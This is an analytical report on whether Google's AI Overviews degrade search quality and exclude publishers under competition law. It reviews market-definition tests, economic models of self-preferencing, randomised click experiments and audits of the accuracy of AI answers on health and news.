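To define a market, authorities usually ask whether a hypothetical sole seller of a product could profitably raise the price by 5% to 10% for a lasting period. If too many customers would switch to an alternative, the market includes that alternative too. This test doesn't work when the price is zero, so authorities can instead ask whether the seller could profitably impose a *small but significant non-transitory decrease in quality* (SSNDQ).

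In *Google Android*, the Commission used this test to ask whether people would leave Android for the iPhone if Android became slightly worse. The General Court held in 2022 that the Commission did not have to put a precise figure on the decline in quality, as long as it was small, significant and lasting. Applying the test to AI answers would mean asking whether people would move to ChatGPT if ordinary search engines became slightly worse.

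The lack of a unit is a weakness, since nobody can say what a 5% drop in relevance would look like. Users may also not notice a small drop and so stay even when good alternatives exist. And if a monopolist has already degraded its product until its users are close to leaving, a further drop will drive many of them away and make the alternatives look like stronger competitors than they are. Economists call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 American case about DuPont's wrapping film.

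The SSNDQ test concerns a hypothetical decrease in quality, so an authority cannot use it to establish whether quality has actually fallen. Google measures the quality of its results with an "information satisfaction" score, which is based on ratings by people it pays. These raters can compare two pages under the same instructions, but they did not have the need that prompted the query. Clicks and repeated searches come from real users but are hard to interpret, because someone who leaves without clicking may be satisfied or may have given up. The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign users to different versions and measure several outcomes, including users' own opinions. In one such experiment on AI Overviews, described in ProMarket, users reported no measurable improvement in search quality.

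### A worked example

Suppose a user asks a question that a website can answer. If Google shows a link to the site, the result is worth 10 to the user and Google earns 2. If Google shows its own answer instead, the result is worth only 8 to the user, perhaps because the summary leaves out a useful detail, but Google earns 5 because the user stays on its page.

| What Google shows | Value to the user | Value to Google | Visit to the website? |
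|---|---|---|---|
| Link | 10 | 2 | Yes |
| Google's answer | 8 | 5 | No |
| An improved answer | 12 | 5 | No |

If Google earns 2 per user from links and 5 per user from the answer, 100 users bring in 200 with links. The answer brings in 500 if they all stay and 200 if only 40 do. Google therefore profits from the worse product as long as fewer than 60% of users leave. This break-even share is 1 − (earnings per user from links ÷ earnings per user from the answer), which here is 1 − 2/5. It depends heavily on the earnings: if the answer earned 2.1 per user instead of 5, losing about 5% of users would wipe out the gain.

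How many users leave depends on their alternatives. If another search engine offered a value of 9 and switching took no effort, everyone who noticed the change would leave. If the best alternative offered only 7, or if people stayed with Google because it was the default on their phones, Google could keep most of its users.

Now suppose Google improves its answer so that it is worth 12 to the user. The website still loses the visit, but the user gains 2. The website loses the same number of visits whether the answer is worth 8 or 12, so lost traffic alone does not prove degradation. Google's decision to show the answer doesn't prove that users benefit either, because Google earns 5 in both cases.

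Google's AI answers will be better than links for some queries and worse for others. Suppose links are worth 10 to users on every query, while an AI answer is worth 12 on 60 queries out of 100 and 8 on the other 40. Over those 100 queries, users get a total of 1,000 if Google shows only links and 1,040 if it always shows AI answers, so an experiment that switched the answers on and off would show that they help. But users would get 1,120 if Google showed AI answers only for the 60 queries where they are better.

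An authority has to decide whether to compare AI answers with the old results page or with the best page Google could reasonably offer now. Only the second comparison would reveal the 40 queries on which users are worse off. But it is harder to make and brings the authority closer to designing the product.

### When biased results harm users

The worked example treats the quality of each result and the revenue it earns as fixed. *Integration and Search Engine Bias* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2014) models how both might change when a search engine buys a website. In the model, a monopoly search engine sends each user to one of two publishers, which offer different content. Users dislike advertisements but cannot see how many a site has before they visit. The search engine and both publishers make their money from advertising.

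The search engine is biased if it sends people to one publisher when they would have been better off with the other. In the simplest version of the model, the share of users whom publisher 1 would serve best is:

x* = 1/2 + (δ₂q₂ − δ₁q₁) / 2t

Here q is the number of advertisements on each site, δ is how much each one annoys users, and t is how much users care about getting the content that suits them. If both sites show four advertisements and annoy users equally, each should get half the traffic. Suppose the search engine buys publisher 1 and cuts its advertisements to three. With δ = 1 and t = 5, publisher 1 should get 60% of users. Sending it that share would not be biased, even though the search engine owns it, but sending it 75% would be biased by 15 percentage points.

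The new owner has a reason to cut the advertisements if advertisers see space on the website as a partial substitute for space on the search page. Less of one then raises the price of the other. Owning the site also means that each user brings in more money, so the search engine has more to lose by driving people away with poor results. But it also earns more directly when it sends people to its own site. Whether users lose overall depends on the assumptions. For two otherwise similar publishers, the model gives these results:

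- If advertisers do not treat the two kinds of space as substitutes, the owner has no reason to cut advertisements. Users get more biased results and nothing in return.
- If users like the advertisements, as they may in a business directory, they lose from having fewer of them as well as from the bias.
- If both publishers offer the same content, the search engine sends everyone to its own site. The rival gets no traffic at all, but users are better off because they see fewer advertisements.

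An AI Overview on how long to boil an egg comes close to the case of identical content. Many sites give the same answer, and the summary lets the reader avoid their pop-ups. Restaurant reviews and investigative articles differ much more, so a reader who stops at the summary may miss something important. The main version of the model also assumes that people deciding whether to use the search engine know how biased it is. That is doubtful for AI answers, because someone who reads only the summary cannot tell what the full article would have added. The model does not cover a search engine that writes its content from its rivals' pages.

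In *A Model of Biased Intermediation*, de Cornière and Taylor (2019) let the favoured firm and its rival change what they offer in response to the bias. Steering gives the favoured firm more customers, so it has more to gain from increasing what it earns on each one. If it does that by raising its price, customers get a worse deal. De Cornière and Taylor call this *conflict*, and under it bias always harms consumers. Under *congruence*, the firm earns more per customer by offering something better, as an ad-funded website does if advertisers pay more to appear beside good content. The favoured site then improves while its rival gets worse, and consumers can gain overall if quality costs little to improve and the two sites are similar enough that a poor match does little harm.

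AI answers could fit either description. If better answers attract advertisers, Google has a reason to keep improving them. But an answer that settles the question at once may save the user two more searches, each with its own advertisements, in which case a better answer would cost Google money. Google's data on revenue per visit could help an authority find out which effect is larger.

The distinction matters for remedies. In the model, forcing the intermediary to recommend both sellers equally often is always ineffective. A duty to give objective advice generally helps consumers under conflict, but can hurt them under congruence because it weakens the favoured firm's incentive to improve. The DMA's ban on favourable ranking looks more like a duty to give objective advice than a duty to recommend sellers equally, since it requires fair criteria and does not guarantee any seller a share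 of visits.

A platform can also sell products in competition with the businesses it hosts. Hagiu, Teh and Wright (2022) study this in *Should Platforms Be Allowed to Sell on Their Own Marketplaces?* In their model, the platform's own product limits what an innovative outside seller can charge, so banning the platform from selling tends to help outside sellers at the expense of consumers. A better policy is generally to let the platform sell but stop it from copying innovative products and steering buyers towards its own. Much of the benefit to consumers from letting the platform sell comes from lower prices, so this argument applies less well to an AI Overview that replaces a free website, although it might apply if the website is behind a paywall. The concern about copying is more relevant, because a publisher has less reason to pay for an investigation if a summary will satisfy most of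 its readers.

### Why a platform might want rivals gone

In *Self-Preferencing and Foreclosure in Digital Markets* (2023), Massimo Motta, a former chief competition economist at the European Commission, reviews recent platform cases and argues that established theories of foreclosure can explain the platforms' conduct where an old objection to those theories does not hold. The objection, associated with economists at the University of Chicago, is that a monopolist benefits from having good products around its own. Better websites, for example, make a search engine more valuable, and a search engine that charged its users could then raise its price.

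One such circumstance, common online, arises when a monopolist's main product is free. Jay Pil Choi, writing for Competition Policy International (2021), points out that the monopolist may then be unable to profit from a rival's better product by raising the price of its main product. This gives it a reason to tie its own version of the rival's product to the free one and take the rival's profits that way.

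The worked example shows why the zero price matters. Suppose Google's answer is worth only 6 to the user. The link is then worth 12 to the user and Google combined, and the answer 11. If Google could charge users for the full value they receive, it would earn more by showing the link. Because Search is free, Google compares only its own earnings, 2 from the link and 5 from the answer, and shows the answer.

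A platform may also want to exclude a rival that could later threaten its main product, as AI assistants might threaten Google Search.

### Local results and the Yelp studies

Of the experiments done before AI answers, those closest to the present dispute concern the box of local businesses that Google shows for searches such as "coffee near me". In 2015 Michael Luca of Harvard Business School, the law professor Tim Wu and several co-authors tested two versions of this box on 2,690 American internet users. One showed Google's own listings and reviews. The other used Google's ranking to choose pages from across the web, including Yelp's. About 32% of users clicked on Google's version and 47% on the alternative. The researchers concluded that Google was degrading its results by excluding competitors.

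The Los Angeles Times' *Yelp researchers take aim at Google search results* (2015) reported that the researchers worked with the data science team at Yelp, which competes with Google in local reviews. David Balto, a former policy director at the Federal Trade Commission, told the newspaper that the study looked like an attempt to "hobble" Google. *Focus on the Evidence*, a rebuttal by de la Mano, Lewis and Leyden, says that Yelp and its allies commissioned the study and that its claims are "not tenable". The critics had interests too, since Leyden's law firm, Cleary Gottlieb, represented Google in *Google Shopping*.

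In *Product Quality and Entering Through Tying* (2019), Hyunjin Kim and Luca treated Google's reviews as a second product tied to its search engine. Users in their randomised experiment again preferred a box that combined Google's reviews with those from other platforms to one with only Google's reviews. Kim and Luca concluded that excluding competitors may have helped Google gain a foothold in reviews, even though users would have preferred an alternative that was easy to provide.

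In the published reply, *Local Search Quality*, a Google economist and two consultants (Curto Millet, Lewis and Stoddart, 2022) object that the experiment used a degraded version of Google's box. The objection is serious because some of the preference for the alternative may reflect faults in the copy. In an earlier version, they also denied that Google had simply chosen to leave Yelp out, saying it was responding to a cease-and-desist notice from Yelp.

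The same argument could arise with AI Overviews. If many publishers use Google's new opt-out and the summaries get worse, Google can say it left out their material at their request. Publishers would answer that Google could have kept the material by paying for it.

The click results are a poor guide to AI answers. When people search for a restaurant, a click suggests they have found a promising one, but a good AI Overview may get no clicks. The two studies also kept the box and varied whose content appeared in it. An AI Overview usually draws on several outside websites, so users' preference for a wider choice of reviews is weak evidence of whether they would rather read a summary or an article.

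### What Amazon's rankings can show

In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) used a browser extension to record the position and characteristics of each product a panel of shoppers saw when they searched the site, and what the shoppers did. Amazon's own brands, such as Amazon Basics, ranked higher than similar products from other companies. The boost was 30% to 60% as large as the one Amazon gives sponsored products.

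The comparison is fairer than a simple count of Amazon products near the top, because it accounts for the characteristics the researchers could observe. But Amazon may have information about a product that the researchers lacked, such as how often buyers return it. Shoppers may also want Amazon Basics ranked higher if they trust it more than an unknown brand with the same rating. The study therefore gives good evidence that Amazon's products get more prominence, but much weaker evidence that shoppers are worse off.

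Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) instead define bias by its results. They call a ranking biased if a different ranking could make consumers or sellers better off without making the other group worse off. Under this definition, a platform that made shoppers somewhat worse off to help outside sellers would not necessarily be biased, but one that made both groups worse off to help itself would be.

AI Overviews appear without rival summaries to compare them with, so researchers would have to study the queries for which Google narrowly decides to show an Overview. A neutral system would stop showing summaries when they no longer help. If users do worse with a summary on these borderline queries, Google is showing summaries too often. An outsider would need Google's scores to identify these queries, but a regulator with the power to demand data could obtain the scores.

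### Google's experiments on its own quality

In 2020 Google studied how making its search results worse would affect its revenue. Judge Mehta cited the study in his 2024 judgment because it showed that Google could significantly reduce the quality of Search without losing search revenue. He reasoned that being able to make a product worse without fear of losing customers is evidence of monopoly power, just as being able to raise its price is.

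This is the most direct evidence that degradation could be profitable, and it came from the company with the best data. In the worked example, it would mean that few users leave when the value of their results falls. But the study shows only that Google could have degraded its results, and it does not address whether an AI Overview is better or worse than the links below it. It also predates ChatGPT. In 2020, a user unhappy with Google could mostly choose only other search engines, whereas many people now have a chatbot on their phones.

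In a more recent experiment, Google removed European news content from its results for 1% of users in eight EU countries, to inform its negotiations over payments to publishers. *Our experiment on the value of European news content* (Liu, 2025) reported that search advertising revenue did not change and usage fell by 0.8%. Liu, a director of economics at Google, presents this as evidence that others greatly overestimate what news is worth to the company.

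The same result could help an enforcer. News readers lost something they had been getting, and almost none of them used Google less. Under the break-even formula, a feature that replaced the news would have to earn only about 0.8% more per remaining visit to offset the lost usage. But the experiment cannot show how much users missed the news. The unchanged revenue is weak evidence on that point because few companies pay to advertise beside a search for a train crash or an election result. Google could make such searches considerably worse before its advertising revenue fell.

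## What experiments show about clicks and user satisfaction

Google's tests on its own results showed how little a worse search page might cost the company, but they did not cover AI Overviews. Two teams of outside researchers have since run experiments on AI Overviews. Agarwal and Sen (2026) report the more detailed results in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They hid the summaries from some Google users for two weeks and counted *organic clicks*, which are clicks on unpaid results that lead to outside websites, and *zero-click searches*, in which the user makes no such click.

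### Hiding AI Overviews from real users

Agarwal and Sen recruited Americans in January 2026 through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and their browsing history had to show ordinary use. The 1,065 who qualified installed a browser extension on their desktop computers. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 participants. It removed every AI Overview for another 374 and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for every search.

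The extension recorded when Google would have shown an AI Overview, even if the user never saw it, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of search in both main groups. Over 95% of people in these groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so they are unlikely to have changed their behaviour to suit the researchers.

The April draft put the fall in organic clicks at 38%. The June version, which PPC Land describes in detail, puts it at 39.8%.

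| Searches that would trigger an AI Overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Organic clicks per search, April | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Organic clicks per search, June | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Zero-click searches, April | 72% | 54% |
| Zero-click searches, June | 73% | 54% |

In the June version, AI Overviews raised the share of zero-click searches by 34.5%. The two groups behaved alike on searches that would not have triggered an Overview, as expected if the extension changed nothing else.

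The 39.8% applies only to searches with an AI Overview, which made up 42% of searches in the April draft. Clicks on these searches fell from an average of 0.61 to 0.38, so websites received about 97 fewer visits per 1,000 searches overall (420 × 0.23). People without AI Overviews made about 640 organic clicks per 1,000 searches, so the overall loss was roughly 15%. If Google showed Overviews on 60% of searches and the effect per search stayed the same, the loss would be 138 visits per 1,000 searches.

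AI Overviews could make up for lost clicks by encouraging people to search more. Agarwal and Sen detected no such effect, but their estimate is imprecise: people made 98 searches on average over the two weeks, and hiding Overviews could have reduced that by as many as 22 or increased it by as many as 12. Each person's total clicks are a better guide because they already reflect any change in the number of searches. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who saw the summaries made about 16 organic clicks over the two weeks, and people who didn't see them made 7.6 more.

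Clicks on advertisements stayed at about 0.02 per search in both groups, so few that a small change could easily have gone undetected. Search Engine Roundtable's *Data* (2026) reports an analysis by the search consultant Aleyda Solis, in which clicks on some shopping queries moved from free results to advertisements. Both findings could be right, since only 12% of the searches in the experiment were for buying something. But the experiment showed no immediate increase in advertising clicks from AI Overviews, so an authority that wanted to show a short-term profit motive would need Google's own revenue data.

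### Position on the page

More than 87% of AI Overviews appeared at the top of the page. In the April draft, hiding an Overview in that position raised organic clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while hiding one lower down made no difference. The first ordinary link gained the most, rising from 0.12 clicks to 0.23. The effect was clear for people looking for information, but not for people trying to reach a particular site or buy something.

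Google decides where each Overview goes and may put one at the top when a summary is likely to settle the question, so prominence may not be the cause of the loss. Agarwal and Sen acknowledge that they did not vary the position at random. An enforcer applying the *Google Shopping* test would want to separate the effect of placement from that of the answer's quality, which this experiment can't do because it removed the answer and its placement together.

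The effect was also larger for people who were comfortable with AI tools. Hiding Overviews gave websites about 0.28 more clicks per search from this group and 0.15 from everyone else. Websites might therefore lose more visits as people get used to AI. However, the search-data company Semrush found that the zero-click rate for keywords with AI Overviews fell from more than 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October, according to AdExchanger. Google was changing which queries triggered Overviews during that period, so the fall may reflect a different mix of queries.

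### The people sent to AI Mode

The AI Mode group made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for people using Google as usual. The researchers counted a whole conversation as one search, so the gap per question is probably wider.

Many people in this group uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, for example by installing another extension that brings back a plain page of links. On a five-point scale, those who stayed rated their satisfaction with Google 1.14 points lower than the ordinary group did, the quality of information 1.15 points lower and the ease of finding it 0.87 points lower. The people who disliked AI Mode most had probably already left, so these figures may understate the dislike. Agarwal and Sen treat the results as exploratory because of this attrition.

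The experiment also required participants to use AI Mode for every search, even to find their bank's login page. Ordinary users can choose it for a long question and use the normal results page for the rest. The low scores are therefore good evidence against making AI Mode the only way to search, but little evidence of how well it serves people who choose it.

### Evidence from other designs

Wang, Gleason, Bart, Wilson and Metaxa reached the same two conclusions in the second experiment, *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience* (2026). Shi, Gu and Zhu cite it in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) among the work on summaries within Google Search. Because the two experiments agree, the main result is less likely to be a quirk of one extension or one group of volunteers.

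Before either experiment, the best-known figures came from the Pew Research Center. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview on only 1% of visits. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

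Pew compared different queries and makes no causal claim. The differences remained after it accounted for query length and form and each person's habits. Pew also had to collect the results pages again on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the original searches, so it may have misjudged which pages had shown an Overview. Google called the study's methodology flawed and its set of queries skewed, according to PPC Land.

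The later experiment allows a rough check on that criticism. In its ordinary group, searches with an AI Overview averaged 0.38 clicks, 40% fewer than the 0.63 for searches without one. Hiding the Overviews at random gave almost the same estimate, 38%, so comparing different queries was not very misleading, at least for these users.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, found a much smaller effect for Wikipedia. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of Search in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France before the study period ended that December. They therefore compared search-engine visits to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with those to the same articles in German and French, before and after May 2024.

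Average monthly search visits to an English article fell from 4,222 to 3,559, or 84.3% of the earlier level. Visits to the German version fell from 624 to 557, or 89.2%. The ratio of these percentages is 0.945, so English visits fell by about 5.5% relative to German visits. The comparison with French gives a relative fall of 4.8%. Xu and colleagues cite the project's earlier estimate of about 15%, which the October 2026 version replaces.

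These figures are averages over all search visits, most of which did not involve an AI Overview. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole decline, their visits would have fallen by about 13%, close to the 15% overall loss in the experiment. The match is partly a coincidence, because Overviews were rarer in 2024 and had reached some other English-speaking countries before the study period ended.

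The Wikipedia estimate also assumes that English and German traffic would have moved in parallel without AI Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested how much drift from other causes would undermine their result. In the German comparison, they could still rule out zero effect with drift of up to 40% of the largest change they saw before May 2024. The limit for French was 35%. That is not a large margin, and some drift could have come from Americans turning to ChatGPT faster than Germans did.

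Shi, Gu and Zhu studied chatbots, using records of American desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. Users visited an outside site after 31.1% of Google queries but only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions. The gap does not show what would happen if people put the same question to both, because a ChatGPT session may involve a task that needs no website, such as drafting a letter. But Meta AI and Gemini also answer in a conversation, so ChatGPT's low figure is probably a better guide to them than the results for AI Overviews.

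The same researchers studied whether people used search engines less once they could search the web through ChatGPT without an account. An earlier version of the study found a 9.4% fall in traditional search, according to PPC Land. The November 2026 version found no detectable change overall, but households that had searched relatively little cut their searches by about 36%. An authority defining a market could use this as evidence that ChatGPT replaces Google for some people but not for others.

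Agarwal and Sen's participants did not know that AI Overviews were missing, so they had no reason to leave Google. This complicates the comparison with a Google that has no AI Overviews. If Google removed them openly, some users might take their questions to ChatGPT, and websites would get back few of the visits they had lost to AI Overviews.

| Study | Comparison | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
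| Agarwal and Sen | Overview shown or hidden at random | 39.8% fewer organic clicks on affected searches | Desktop volunteers, two weeks |
| Chapekis and colleagues | Searches with and without an Overview | Clicks on 8% of page visits, against 15% | Different queries |
| Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan | Wikipedia in English and in German or French | About 5% fewer search visits | One website, partial exposure |
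| Shi and colleagues | ChatGPT sessions and Google queries | Outside visits after 5.4%, against 31.1% | Different tasks |

Figures from the search industry vary even more, largely because they measure different things. According to PPC Land, the marketing-software company Ahrefs estimated that AI Overviews cut clicks to the top-ranked page by 34.5% in April 2025 and by 58% in February 2026. In Agarwal and Sen's April draft, the first link lost 48% of its clicks when an Overview appeared at the top. Publishers usually report changes over time, which also reflect the effects of chatbots and shifts in the news. Digital Content Next, a trade body, found a median year-on-year fall of 10% in visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025, according to Xu and colleagues. Digiday reported that British magazine publishers told the CMA many brands were getting 10% to 25% fewer clicks per appearance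 in search results, even where their rankings were stable.

### Google's claims about traffic and click quality

Google says that AI Overviews help the web. Its head of Search, Liz Reid, has argued that people who click after seeing one are more likely to buy something and stay longer on the site. In an August 2025 blog post, she wrote that total organic clicks from Search to websites were roughly stable from a year earlier, and that slightly more of them were "quality clicks", after which the user does not quickly go back. The post gave no figures for either claim.

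Stable total traffic is compatible with the experiments. A 15% fall in clicks per search leaves total clicks unchanged if the number of searches grows by about 18%, and Google has reported strong growth in searches. But if the additional searches would have happened anyway, websites still get fewer visits than they would have without AI Overviews.

The total can also stay stable while some sites gain and others lose. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention a study that found Reddit communities had more comments and commenters after exposure to AI Overviews. Google often cites Reddit in its summaries, so Reddit may gain some of what other sites lose.

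The claim about quality is easier to test. If AI Overviews mainly removed visits from people who would have glanced at a page and left, then hiding the Overviews should have brought those people back and made the average visit worse. PPC Land says that the June version found no meaningful difference between the groups in how often people used the back button, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, or how long they stayed. These measures don't cover purchases or subscriptions, so Reid could still be right about buyers. Google has the data to settle this, at least for websites that use its advertising and analytics tools.

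### Does unchanged satisfaction mean no benefit?

At the end of the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen asked participants how satisfied they were with Google overall, how good the information was and how easy it was to find. On average, people with and without AI Overviews gave almost identical answers, about 4 out of 5. About 90% of those who remained active completed the survey.

The AI Mode group shows that this survey can detect a change people strongly dislike, but it is less likely to detect a small convenience. Suppose an AI Overview saves 15 seconds each time it appears. A typical participant saw about 41 in two weeks, which would save about ten minutes, or less than a minute a day. Hardly anyone would raise a score from 4 to 5 for that, yet the total saving across Google's billions of users would be very large. The questions were also about Google as a whole, and most searches had no Overview.

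Time would therefore be a better measure of convenience. The registered plan for *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) lists time spent on the search page among the main outcomes and the survey among the secondary ones, but the April draft gives no result for time. Such a result would need careful interpretation, because someone who reads a summary may spend longer on Google but finish the whole task sooner.

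The setting may also have hidden some benefits, because a summary could save more effort on a phone, where opening and comparing several pages is slower than on a desktop. The participants were regular internet users who take paid studies, and may be better than most people at finding what they need among links. Two weeks is too short for someone to develop new search habits. The results describe AI Overviews in January and February 2026. Google has changed the product since then, and better summaries might measurably increase satisfaction and reduce clicks further.

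Asking people sooner after a search would help measure their satisfaction. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) collected a rating of the AI overview after each query, while the person still remembered what they had wanted. Those ratings do not show whether people would have been happier with links alone. An experiment could test this by hiding some Overviews at random and asking after each search whether the person had found what they needed, though it would still miss errors that users fail to notice.

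The satisfaction result is good evidence against a large benefit or harm that users notice, but weak evidence against a small one. People who saw AI Overviews did not rate Google any lower, so the survey does not support the claim that Overviews have made Search worse for the average user.

### What an enforcer could prove with these results

The experiments are most useful for showing that AI Overviews are capable of excluding websites that depend on Google. They show that an Overview diverts visits, and random assignment rules out most other explanations. How serious the loss is depends on the site. A rough formula is:

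share of all visits lost = g × a × 0.4

Here g is the share of a site's visits that would come from Google without AI Overviews, a is the share of those visits that would come from searches with an Overview, and 0.4 is the experimental effect.

A how-to site that would get 80% of its visits from Google without Overviews might lose about 27% of all its visits, because Xu and colleagues found Overviews on 84% of trending queries beginning with "how". A political news site that would get 40% of its visits from Google, mostly from searches about politics, might lose only about 1%, because 7.5% of trending political queries triggered an Overview. Trending queries are an imperfect guide to either site's traffic, and the effect may differ by subject. Still, the difference is so large that a case about reference and advice sites looks considerably stronger than the case about news that Davies proposed.

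The results are also relevant to the European Commission's concern about unfair terms. If Google argues that it sends publishers visitors in return for using their text, the Commission can answer that Google now sends them about 40% fewer visitors from searches where it uses their text in a summary.

Harm to users is much harder to establish. A finding that users are equally satisfied does not show that quality fell, and neither experiment followed users long enough to see whether publishers with fewer visitors produce less. In ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen say that they did not address market definition or exclusionary conduct, and that their study does not establish an antitrust violation. An enforcer would also need evidence that publishers cannot replace the lost visits and that Google treats a comparable service worse than its own. In the American publishers' cases, Judge Mehta's main objections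 concerned the lack of an agreement and of a second product, and better traffic data would not have resolved them.

The experiments also don't show what a publisher would gain by opting out, because the extension removed the whole summary, which one site cannot do by leaving. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) reports that sites worldwide have been able to leave AI Overviews since 31 August 2026 without losing their place in the ordinary ranking. Agarwal and Sen found that links inside AI Overviews received only about 8% of clicks, so a publisher that opts out probably gives up few visits but has little reason to expect the lost 40% back.

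## Accuracy, choice of sources and the supply of information

People can be satisfied with an answer that is wrong, so Agarwal and Sen's survey is weak evidence about accuracy. Other researchers have checked AI answers against the pages they cite, or against answers known to be correct. AI answers could also lower the quality of information in the long run if the websites they draw on publish less.

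### Which pages an AI Overview cites

The broadest audit, by Xu and colleagues, examined 61,212 links in 7,583 AI Overviews. Google showed Overviews more often for questions and for longer queries. They appeared for 10% of single-word queries and 58% of queries with six or more words.

Google describes the sources as "top web results", but on average, 31.5% of the websites cited in an Overview were among the first five ordinary results, and 29.8% were not on the first page. To see whether the cited websites were better, the researchers used a credibility score from 0 to 1, based on expert and public ratings of news sites. For example, Reuters scores 1.000 and Facebook scores 0.407.

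| Ordinary results compared | Average score, Overview's sources | Average score, ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The comparison depends on how far down the page people read. The sources in Overviews look much more credible than those on the page as a whole, partly because half of the page's links led to social networks, forums and video sites, compared with 14% of the links in Overviews. But most users concentrate on the first few results, which were slightly more credible than the Overviews' sources. The credibility scores covered only 60% of the Overview links and 49% of the ordinary ones. On this evidence, an enforcer could not argue that Google has generally switched to worse sources.

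### Are the claims supported, and are they true?

Xu and colleagues then split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model check each one against the cited pages. The pages supported 89% of the claims. Another 7.0% did not appear in any cited page, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the sources conflicted on the remaining 1.4%. One Overview said that the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, but its source said that the spacecraft would only loop around it.

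The 11% figure is probably too high, because the researchers did not collect text from social media and video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed before the researchers could save the pages.

Checking whether a cited page supports a claim doesn't settle whether the claim is true, since the page can be wrong and unsupported claims can be true. At the request of the *New York Times*, Oumi, a company that sells software for building AI models, tested the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews in October 2025 and again in February 2026, using 4,326 factual questions from a public test called SimpleQA. According to the newspaper's article, reprinted in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, accuracy rose from 85% to 91% after Google moved from Gemini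 2 to Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that the cited pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%, which made correct answers harder for readers to check against those pages.

Google said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and does not reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores change by no more than about three percentage points on a corrected version that Google made. This reply addresses the errors but not the choice of questions. Few people ask Google when Bob Marley's home became a museum, so the 9% error rate is a poor estimate for everyday searches. Oumi also checked answers only against the passages that Google's links pointed to. If the model had read more of each page, some of the "unsupported" answers were in fact supported.

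### Health questions

Health was the best-supported subject in the audit by Xu and colleagues, with 94.8% of claims supported. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) report a much worse result on harder questions. In September 2026, they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. An Overview appeared for 96.4% of the questions.

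The researchers estimate that the cited pages supported 57% of the statements they could check, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. Factual claims with no citation made up 21% of all statements. One Overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of its sources advised.

Overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness, and they lost most of the missing points for leaving things out. For 2,065 of the questions, doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the Overviews made one. When a question described an emergency, however, the Overview referred the user to care with suitable urgency 95% of the time. The questions averaged 44 words, far longer than a normal search, and the doctors had written their criteria for somewhat longer answers, both of which probably lowered the scores.

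Agnoli and colleagues also found no relationship between an answer's accuracy and how well its sources supported it. Overviews without citations were about as accurate as the rest. The model may be answering partly from its training and finding citations afterwards, though the study could not establish this. If so, an Overview would look less like a search result under the DMA, and paying publishers by citation count would be a mistake, because the cited pages would not be where the answer came from.

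For competition law, the most important gap is that the researchers did not mark the ordinary search results against the doctors' criteria. The study therefore does not show whether a user who read only the linked pages would have learned more or less than one who read the Overview. The researchers did compare the sources. The Overviews cited fewer than half of the pages in the top five ordinary results, and relied more on commercial sites such as WebMD and less on university and government sites. The ordinary results scored slightly higher on four of six measures of credibility.

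The *Guardian* had reported more alarming individual examples in January. One Overview contained advice that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat foods, the opposite of standard guidance (Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals*, 2026). Google said that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the Overviews linked to reputable sources (Search Engine Journal). It nevertheless removed the Overviews for two queries about liver tests (Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare*). The newspaper also found that the same search could produce different summaries at different times, so a plaintiff would need repeated tests, not just a screenshot.

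In July, Common Sense Media, a campaign group for children's online safety, used child accounts to test both of Google's AI answer products. Its report, *Google Search*, covers 2,624 interactions on subjects including homework and mental health crises. The group rated the products an "Unacceptable Risk" for children, and Google disputed its claims, Bonggolto (2026) reported in *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards*.

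### Gemini and the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, is the main evidence on how assistants handle news. Journalists rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found at least one significant problem in almost half. Gemini did worst, with such problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of the others (EBU (2025)). The main reason was missing, misleading or wrong attribution, which affected 72% of Gemini's answers and less than 25% of any other assistant's, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

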